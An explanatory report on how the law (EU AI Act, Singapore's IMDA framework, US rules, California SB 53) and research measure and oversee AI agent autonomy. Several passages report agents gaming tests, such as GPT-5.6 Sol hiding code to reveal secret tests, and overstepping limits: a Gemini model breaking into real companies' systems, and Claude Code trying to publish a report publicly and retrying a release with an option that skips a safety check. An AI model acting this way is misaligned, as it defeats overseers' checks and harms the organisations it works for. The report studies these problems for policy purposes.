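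Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, which the Commission describes as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use. Because adaptiveness is optional, the Act covers systems whose behaviour stays fixed as well as those that change. The Commission treats adaptiveness and autonomy as separate dimensions.

The Act's wording closely follows a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which revised it in November 2023. The OECD defines an AI system by its inference and its outputs, then adds in a separate sentence that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can qualify without any autonomy. The EU requires some, but the Commission interprets that condition so generously that the two definitions probably cover nearly the same software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini,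 Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer OECD typology from February 2026 that distinguishes agentic systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact.

Nannini and colleagues regard the EU definition as deliberately broad. Legislators chose to regulate AI systems by function so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the definition for each new architecture. The broad definition also puts little burden on companies, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

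### Does the definition reach agents?

In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents, pointing to risks from autonomous operation, interactions between systems and misuse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, answered with "preliminary observations". By November Lagodinsky had asked for clarification, warning that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* reports Virkkunen's view that agents "mainly" have elements of general-purpose AI systems and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply.

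*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, from the European Commission's help desk for the Act, states more firmly that the existing rules apply to AI agents. It acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. It says the Act's definitions are still "sufficient to cover AI agents", because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

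An agent seems to count as an AI system under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. The definition doesn't mention actions, but its list of outputs is open-ended and includes decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Sending a payment easily fits that description, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition. It is much less clear which duties follow.

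Events in 2026 made this a practical problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test one of Google's Gemini models got into three real companies' systems, partly by guessing login details. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. The dispute is more likely to be about when the Act's duties apply than about whether these were AI systems. Many of the duties apply when a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops and supplies a system, puts the system on the market or into service, and these incidents happened in tests.

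### Autonomy as a factor in risk

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model falls under the chapter on general-purpose AI, while the agent is a system with its own rules, and different companies may be responsible for each. Autonomy affects the two classifications very differently.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to take extra steps to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Point (e) of Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, covers evaluations of a model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission writes that these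 factors "can be decisive".

It is slightly awkward to speak of a model's level of autonomy, because Feng and colleagues took a single model through all five of their levels by changing only the design around it. Point (e) makes more sense if it refers to possible autonomy, meaning what the model can do unaided once somebody gives it tools. This is reasonable to assess when a model's developer cannot foresee every use, but the assessment is of little help in judging any particular deployment.

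The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. When they assess systemic risk, they have to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati write in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, where no single output is harmful, but offers no guidance on reducing them and doesn't settle whether the model's developer is responsible for them.

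Autonomy has almost no influence on whether a system is "high-risk", the important category for systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity check. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas such as employment, policing and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III. Human involvement "has no effect", because a person's presence doesn't change what the system is for.

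As a partial exception, a provider can exempt a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that only improves something a person has finished, unless the system profiles people. The amount of human involvement may help show that the work is preparatory. But the European Commission warns that a provider can't take a system out of the category "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

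The draft mentions agents directly in one place, in a passage on AI systems that work together. If several systems jointly influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would treat them as a single system, even if some would be exempt on their own. This includes "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" where those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A company couldn't, for example, split recruitment among one agent that reads applications, another that scores them and a third that drafts rejections, and then present each as a minor clerical aid. Genuinely separable preparatory functions could still qualify for the exemption.

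The table applies these rules to the invoice systems and a few neighbours.

| System | Acts without a person? | AI system under the Act? | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that pays invoices by fixed rules | Yes | No | No |
| Invoice classifier, read by a clerk | No | Yes | No |
| Payment assistant | No | Yes | No |
| Payment agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter | No | Yes | Yes |
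| Agent that decides which private customers may buy on credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The payment agent is not high-risk because paying suppliers is not on the list. Nannini and colleagues likewise classify invoice-processing agents as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. Under the draft guidelines, that assessment must concern natural persons, so judging the timber company's finances wouldn't count. The recruitment tool is high-risk even though it never acts. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent's regulatory position depends on its domain, the type of external action it takes and whose rights it affects.

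Many agents could still count as high-risk under one provision in the draft because they are general-purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. An assistant sold for any task, with no stated operating conditions, would therefore probably be high-risk from the start, whether it acts alone or only drafts text. This gives developers a reason to specify operating conditions, which most general-purpose agents lack.

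The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The high-risk rules will also start later than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

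Autonomy matters more once a system is classed as high-risk, because Article 14 then requires human oversight. The Commission's guidelines on the definition call autonomy "an important consideration" in designing that oversight. Nannini and colleagues add that the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider the level of autonomy. That standard wasn't ready in October 2026, when the European Parliament's researchers counted one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. For now, providers have very little official detail on how much oversight each level of autonomy requires.

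### A limit for the deployer to design

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a January press release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. The framework itself, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends measures but does not impose legal duties. Version 1.5 followed in May.

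The framework distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy, which it defines as the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can read every file on a company's servers but change nothing, and can decide how to investigate faults, has a small action space and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can edit files and browse the web but needs approval at every step has a large action space and little autonomy.

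Separating autonomy from action space is useful because limits on each fail in different ways. The furniture maker could reduce the agent's autonomy by having its clerk approve each payment, but this would stop the €4,800 fraud only if the clerk noticed the changed account number. The company could instead reduce the action space by removing the agent's permission to edit suppliers' bank details and having the bank accept payments only to accounts on file. The fraudulent message might still convince the agent, but the money couldn't go to the new account.

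In assessing risk, IMDA mostly links autonomy to how likely an error is, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. It links the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions to how much harm an error does. Access to external systems counts toward both likelihood and harm, because it exposes an agent to malicious text and also gives it more to damage.

IMDA's definition of autonomy combines how freely an agent plans with how often a person intervenes, though the two can vary separately. An agent that follows a rigid checklist all night with nobody watching has little freedom to plan and no supervision. An agent that makes its own plan but asks before each step has a lot of freedom to plan and close supervision. IMDA's illustration treats a fixed procedure and step-by-step approval as interchangeable ways of lowering autonomy, but only approval lets a person stop a particular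 action.

For human involvement, the framework reduces Feng and colleagues' five levels to four. It distinguishes approval at significant steps, such as before a payment, from approval only at critical ones, such as payments above a set amount. Feng and colleagues' scale puts two of the furniture maker's arrangements, approval of every payment and approval only above €1,000, at the same level. The framework comes closer to separating them, but the match is imperfect because IMDA expects the person who approves significant steps to be able to take over at any time, and the clerk can only accept or refuse.

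IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over limits written into the agent's instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block the tool instead of telling the model to avoid it, because someone may trick the model into ignoring the instruction, or the model may lose track of it. IMDA also advises that an agent should never have more authority than the person who authorises it. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to release €10,000 shouldn't be able to start an agent that can release that amount.

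One of the framework's case studies shows how a company turned this advice into rules. Dayos, an automation firm, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent and scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

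Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate. Its judgement that access requests are fully reversible is also debatable, because withdrawing an impostor's access doesn't recover anything the impostor has already copied. Scoring an action by whether its immediate effect can be undone may understate the risk.

Identity is a weak point in any such design. IMDA notes that current systems for logging in and granting permissions generally assume a single user with fixed rights, and that they struggle when one agent serves several people or starts other agents. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requested comments on securing agents in January 2026. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering security, identity and whether different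 companies' agents can work together. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so this work, like Singapore's, would mainly help companies that already want to set limits.

### A condition that triggers duties or defines a harm

Some legal texts define autonomy by whether a person is involved at a specific moment. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A missile that flies itself to a target chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous. The definition concerns two functions, choosing a target and attacking it, and doesn't mention AI or any general level of independence.

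A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, a human veto doesn't take a system out of the category. The definition therefore depends on whether the weapon can act without the operator, regardless of what the operator does in a given case.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. It exempts some systems from this approval, including supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks and do not target people. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must also allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate may depend on the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't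 require a person to approve each shot. It also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, such as an agent that breaks into computer networks.

An older definition in American commercial law comes close to distinguishing agents from tools. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". The furniture maker's payment agent meets this definition, while the assistant doesn't, because the clerk reviews its drafts. But the fixed payment script meets it too, because the drafters wanted to establish that automated dealings could form contracts, whether or not the program could infer anything.

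California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses the absence of human oversight to define one kind of catastrophic risk. The law applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct. One kind is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce such risks.

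SB 53 lists expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons separately from unsupervised conduct, with no condition about oversight. A model giving such help may be purely a tool, answering questions for a person who then does the harm. The clause on unsupervised conduct covers cases in which the model itself acts. A third item covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, even if no crime is involved. SB 53 distinguishes tool-like harms from agentic ones more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, without using the word "agent".

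The statute does not define "meaningful", though much depends on the word. If an agent stole money while an employee was approving several hundred of its actions an hour, the developer could argue that a human was supervising it. A court would then have to consider whether the employee could realistically have noticed and stopped the theft. That is a question of exercised autonomy, and answering it would require evidence of what the employee saw and did.

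## Measuring how autonomous an agent is

Researchers test what an agent could do without help (possible autonomy), inspect products and their documentation for what it is allowed to do (permitted autonomy), and use records to see what it does in practice (exercised autonomy). The three can differ a lot. The furniture maker's agent might be able to handle 95 invoices in 100 correctly without help, while the company lets it pay only those up to €1,000 without approval. Its exercised autonomy also depends on whether the clerk who approves the larger payments studies each one or approves the whole batch with little review.

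### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how autonomous an agent could be is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task.

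METR next fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, one way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any value of *b*.

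A 50% success rate is of little use to anyone running a payment agent. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because those would require many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a horizon doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

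The time horizon measures how hard a task is. People often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone, a reading METR explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also says that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them up. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays invoices all year is doing one short task many times, and it could run unattended for months with a horizon of well under an hour.

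### What the 2026 figures can support

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

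Growth from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, which is slower than the reported rate. But the one-hour figure comes from METR's original tasks and the 27-hour figure from the new ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy, and from May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable.

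The old set had long had few tasks at the longest durations. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The trend also depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a single modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

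Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI system either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

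The growth rate seems more robust than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also change the doubling time. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably expect horizons to keep growing fast, but a rule that applied at exactly 24 hours would depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis.

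Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. An agent that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, and its cheating is a good reason for a deployer to supervise it.

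METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, which involves other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

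In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably reflect the extrapolations more than METR's tests, since Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Still, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a deployer should expect less from an agent at work than its horizon suggests.

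### The least help an agent needs

METR's agents work without human help. Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation, in which the evaluator sets a pass mark and grades the agent by how little user involvement it needs to reach that mark.

Suppose the furniture maker tests its agent on 100 old invoices, some fraudulent, and sets the pass mark at 97. It runs the test first with the clerk only watching, then with more and more help. It later repeats the test with a better model. The scores here are invented.

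| Help from the clerk | Level if the agent passes | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 5 | 91 | 98 |
| Approves or rejects payments and helps when the agent is stuck | 4 | 95 | 99 |
| Also advises on how to check each invoice | 3 | 98 | 99 |

With the current model, the agent needs advice to pass, so it is at level 3. The better model lets it pass unaided, which raises it to level 5.

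This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision. The furniture maker changed only the model. If its software still holds every payment until the clerk approves it, the design gives the agent no more autonomy than before, yet the agent's grade has risen by two levels. The company could also delete the approval step and keep the weaker model, which would increase the agent's autonomy by design without changing how much help the agent needs.

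One possible defence is that the design also affects the test. An agent whose software stops before every payment can't finish while the clerk only watches, however good its model is, so it can't reach level 5. As long as the evaluator leaves this approval step in place, the grade reflects the lower of what the design allows and what the agent can manage. But if the evaluator removes it to see how the agent copes alone, the test measures possible autonomy, much as METR's does.

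The result is more useful as an upper limit on the agent's autonomy than as a description of how the agent is used. A level 5 result would mean that the agent can meet the pass mark alone on this kind of invoice, but the company could still decide to run it at level 4. An upper limit would also suit Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates. The limit would depend on the pass mark, however. If the pass mark were 90 correct invoices out of 100, the current model would also reach level 5. Whether nine wrong payments are acceptable is a business decision, and possibly a legal one.

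The helper also matters, since an experienced clerk may rescue an agent that a new clerk couldn't. Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as users too, so an agent that has to consult a second agent before each step has little autonomy by their definition, even if no person is involved. Anyone who wants to know about human oversight would have to check whether a person or another agent gave the help.

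### What the product allows

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose reading the code that runs a deployed agent to find out what it has permission to do, which a test of ability can't show. They score the code on the impact the agent can have and on the oversight built around it, and demonstrate the approach on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Because nobody has to run the agent, the inspection is cheap and carries no risk of the agent taking a harmful action, such as sending money to a fraudster.

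At the furniture maker, an inspector would look in the code for the tool that releases payments, the line that compares the amount with €1,000, and what happens when the clerk doesn't answer. Someone who only watched the agent pay small bills for a week might never see any of this.

Code inspection can also miss things. The bank may enforce a limit that appears nowhere in the company's code, and an outside server may add a tool after the inspection. Inspectors also need access to the code, and developers had released it for only 33 of the 67 systems in *The AI Agent Index*, a survey of agents available at the end of 2024.

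Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, relied on what companies publish about their products. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. To be included, an agent had to meet all four of these conditions:

- It can do most of a task without continuous input from its user.
- It can pursue a high-level goal, in practice by reliably making at least three tool calls by itself.
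- It can choose its tools and change things on a computer, as well as read them.
- It can handle vague instructions and new tasks.

It also had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that works without programming, and either the product or its developer had to be prominent. A valuation of $1 billion, for instance, was enough to count as prominent. The furniture maker's agent would not qualify because it does one job for one company. The Index therefore shows what large developers offer but contains very little about the narrow agents that businesses build for themselves.

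The 30 products are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at levels 4 and 5 of the Feng scale, and users have little chance to step in during a task. Business platforms tend to have low autonomy while someone designs a workflow and much more once it runs. For several products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent that was already running.

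They recorded 45 fields for each product, including approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. Across all products, they found no public information for 17% of entries, but that share rose to 56% (135 of 240) for entries about safety. Only four products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

A safeguard may exist even if its field is empty. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and they mark "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A business choosing among these agents would often have to ask the seller whether a stop control exists, and trust the answer.

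Even complete documentation would usually describe only the range of autonomy an agent is permitted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval, and the manual can't show which setting people choose.

### What agents do in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data. Records from Claude Code let Anthropic follow whole sessions, but they cover only one product. Tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can examine those calls only one at a time.

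Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only about one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell somewhat.

The increase was smooth, without a jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models were already capable of more autonomy than people gave them, and that users were gradually extending their trust. It also contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. Much of the difference disappears when both are measured in the agent's working time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person,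 a task that takes a person five hours takes the agent about an hour.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the idea of unused autonomy, but better models that needed less help would produce the same pattern.

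People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

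That is plausible, but the interruptions can't show that anybody was watching the other 91% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

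The agent also stopped by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight, but it can't tell whether they came at the right moments. The furniture maker's agent would stop to ask about the timber invoice only if it noticed something odd.

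Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest.

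The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it is a share of calls, not tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would contain 0.8 of them on average. They surely aren't, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files dozens of times before anything leaves the machine. The payment agent might make twelve harmless lookups and then one transfer that can't be undone, so the task would have an irreversible result even though twelve of its thirteen calls were reversible.

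Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the calls, and privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying data. In their checks, Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. An approval also counts as involvement even if the user clicked it without reading. However, the figure leaves out any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see. Some of the most alarming calls, including attempts to plant hidden code that steals login keys, were probably security tests.

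Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and such rules would make its product slower to use. The data show that many experienced users abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but not whether those users had fewer accidents than the ones who kept it, which a regulator would need to know.

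Later data haven't settled this. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, running to April 2026, but mainly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code from outside Anthropic, combined turn length and the amount of human involvement with productivity data from GitHub. Its dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it.

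Developers can't fill the gap by themselves. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a single session, so when another company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic can't reconstruct what that agent did from start to finish. The deployer, here the furniture maker, is much better placed to do this. It could log how long the clerk had each payment open, whether they looked at the purchase order, and how many payments they refused. It could also occasionally insert a fake invoice to see whether anyone catches it.

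## Human oversight of long chains of action

A tool-like system comes with a human check that nobody has to design. When the furniture maker's assistant drafts a payment order, no money moves until the clerk sends it, even if the clerk is ill or busy. The clerk may notice an unfamiliar account number before sending it. The payment agent removes this check because it can act without the clerk. The company can add a person back, but it must then build an approval step, pay someone to do the approving, and make sure that person examines the payments.

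A person who must act on a tool's output has a chance to catch its mistakes, but often misses them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research finding that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Careless acceptance is therefore a problem with tools too, but an agent makes many more decisions for each person to oversee, and it may keep acting when the person does nothing.

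### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

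- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. The article comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work. In principle, an agent could comply by working freely while a person who can stop it watches.

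The list in Article 14 is better suited to a system that produces a score than to one that acts. A clerk can disregard a suspicion score, but once an agent has made a payment, the clerk can only try to reverse it. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for Article 14 will have to address this gap in the oversight of multi-step work.

The clause on automation bias has a different weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider must enable awareness of the bias, even though it arises at the deployer's workplace. This duty would also be hard to enforce, since proving that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision was.

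### Errors over a hundred steps

If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of *n* faultless steps is *p* to the power *n*. With a 99% success rate per step, the chance of 100 faultless steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Real errors probably cluster instead of occurring independently, since METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length. In an extreme case, a 1% error rate per step could mean that one chain in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 have no errors.

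Recovery changes the result even more. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. A coding agent can often do this, because a crash shows that something is wrong. But when the payment agent pays a fraudster, the bank reports a successful transfer, so the agent sees nothing to repair.

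Agents can also cause harm when they try to recover from a failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a safety check stopped a software release and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Persistence makes agents more reliable over long tasks, but it also leads them to take actions nobody intended.

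### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, each taking 200 actions an hour, and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each action. That makes 200,000 actions and 2 million seconds of review every hour. Keeping up would take about 556 people reviewing without a pause. Doing this around the clock with staff on 40-hour weeks would take more than 2,300 employees.

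Ten seconds per decision is also optimistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary approval prompt and 38.6 seconds when volunteers saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps.

| Actions reviewed | Seconds per review | Reviewers needed at any moment |
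|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 556 |
| All | 16.3 | 906 |
| All | 38.6 | 2,144 |
| 0.8% | 38.6 | 17 |

The last row uses the share of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of agents in use. That share may be very different for another company's agents, but here reviewing only those actions cuts the number of reviewers from 2,144 to 17, which is why almost nobody proposes reviewing every action.

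### How well people supervise automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the basic problem in factories and cockpits. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens. When the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

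Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use and an operator needs time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A clerk asked to approve an agent's eightieth step has had no such preparation.

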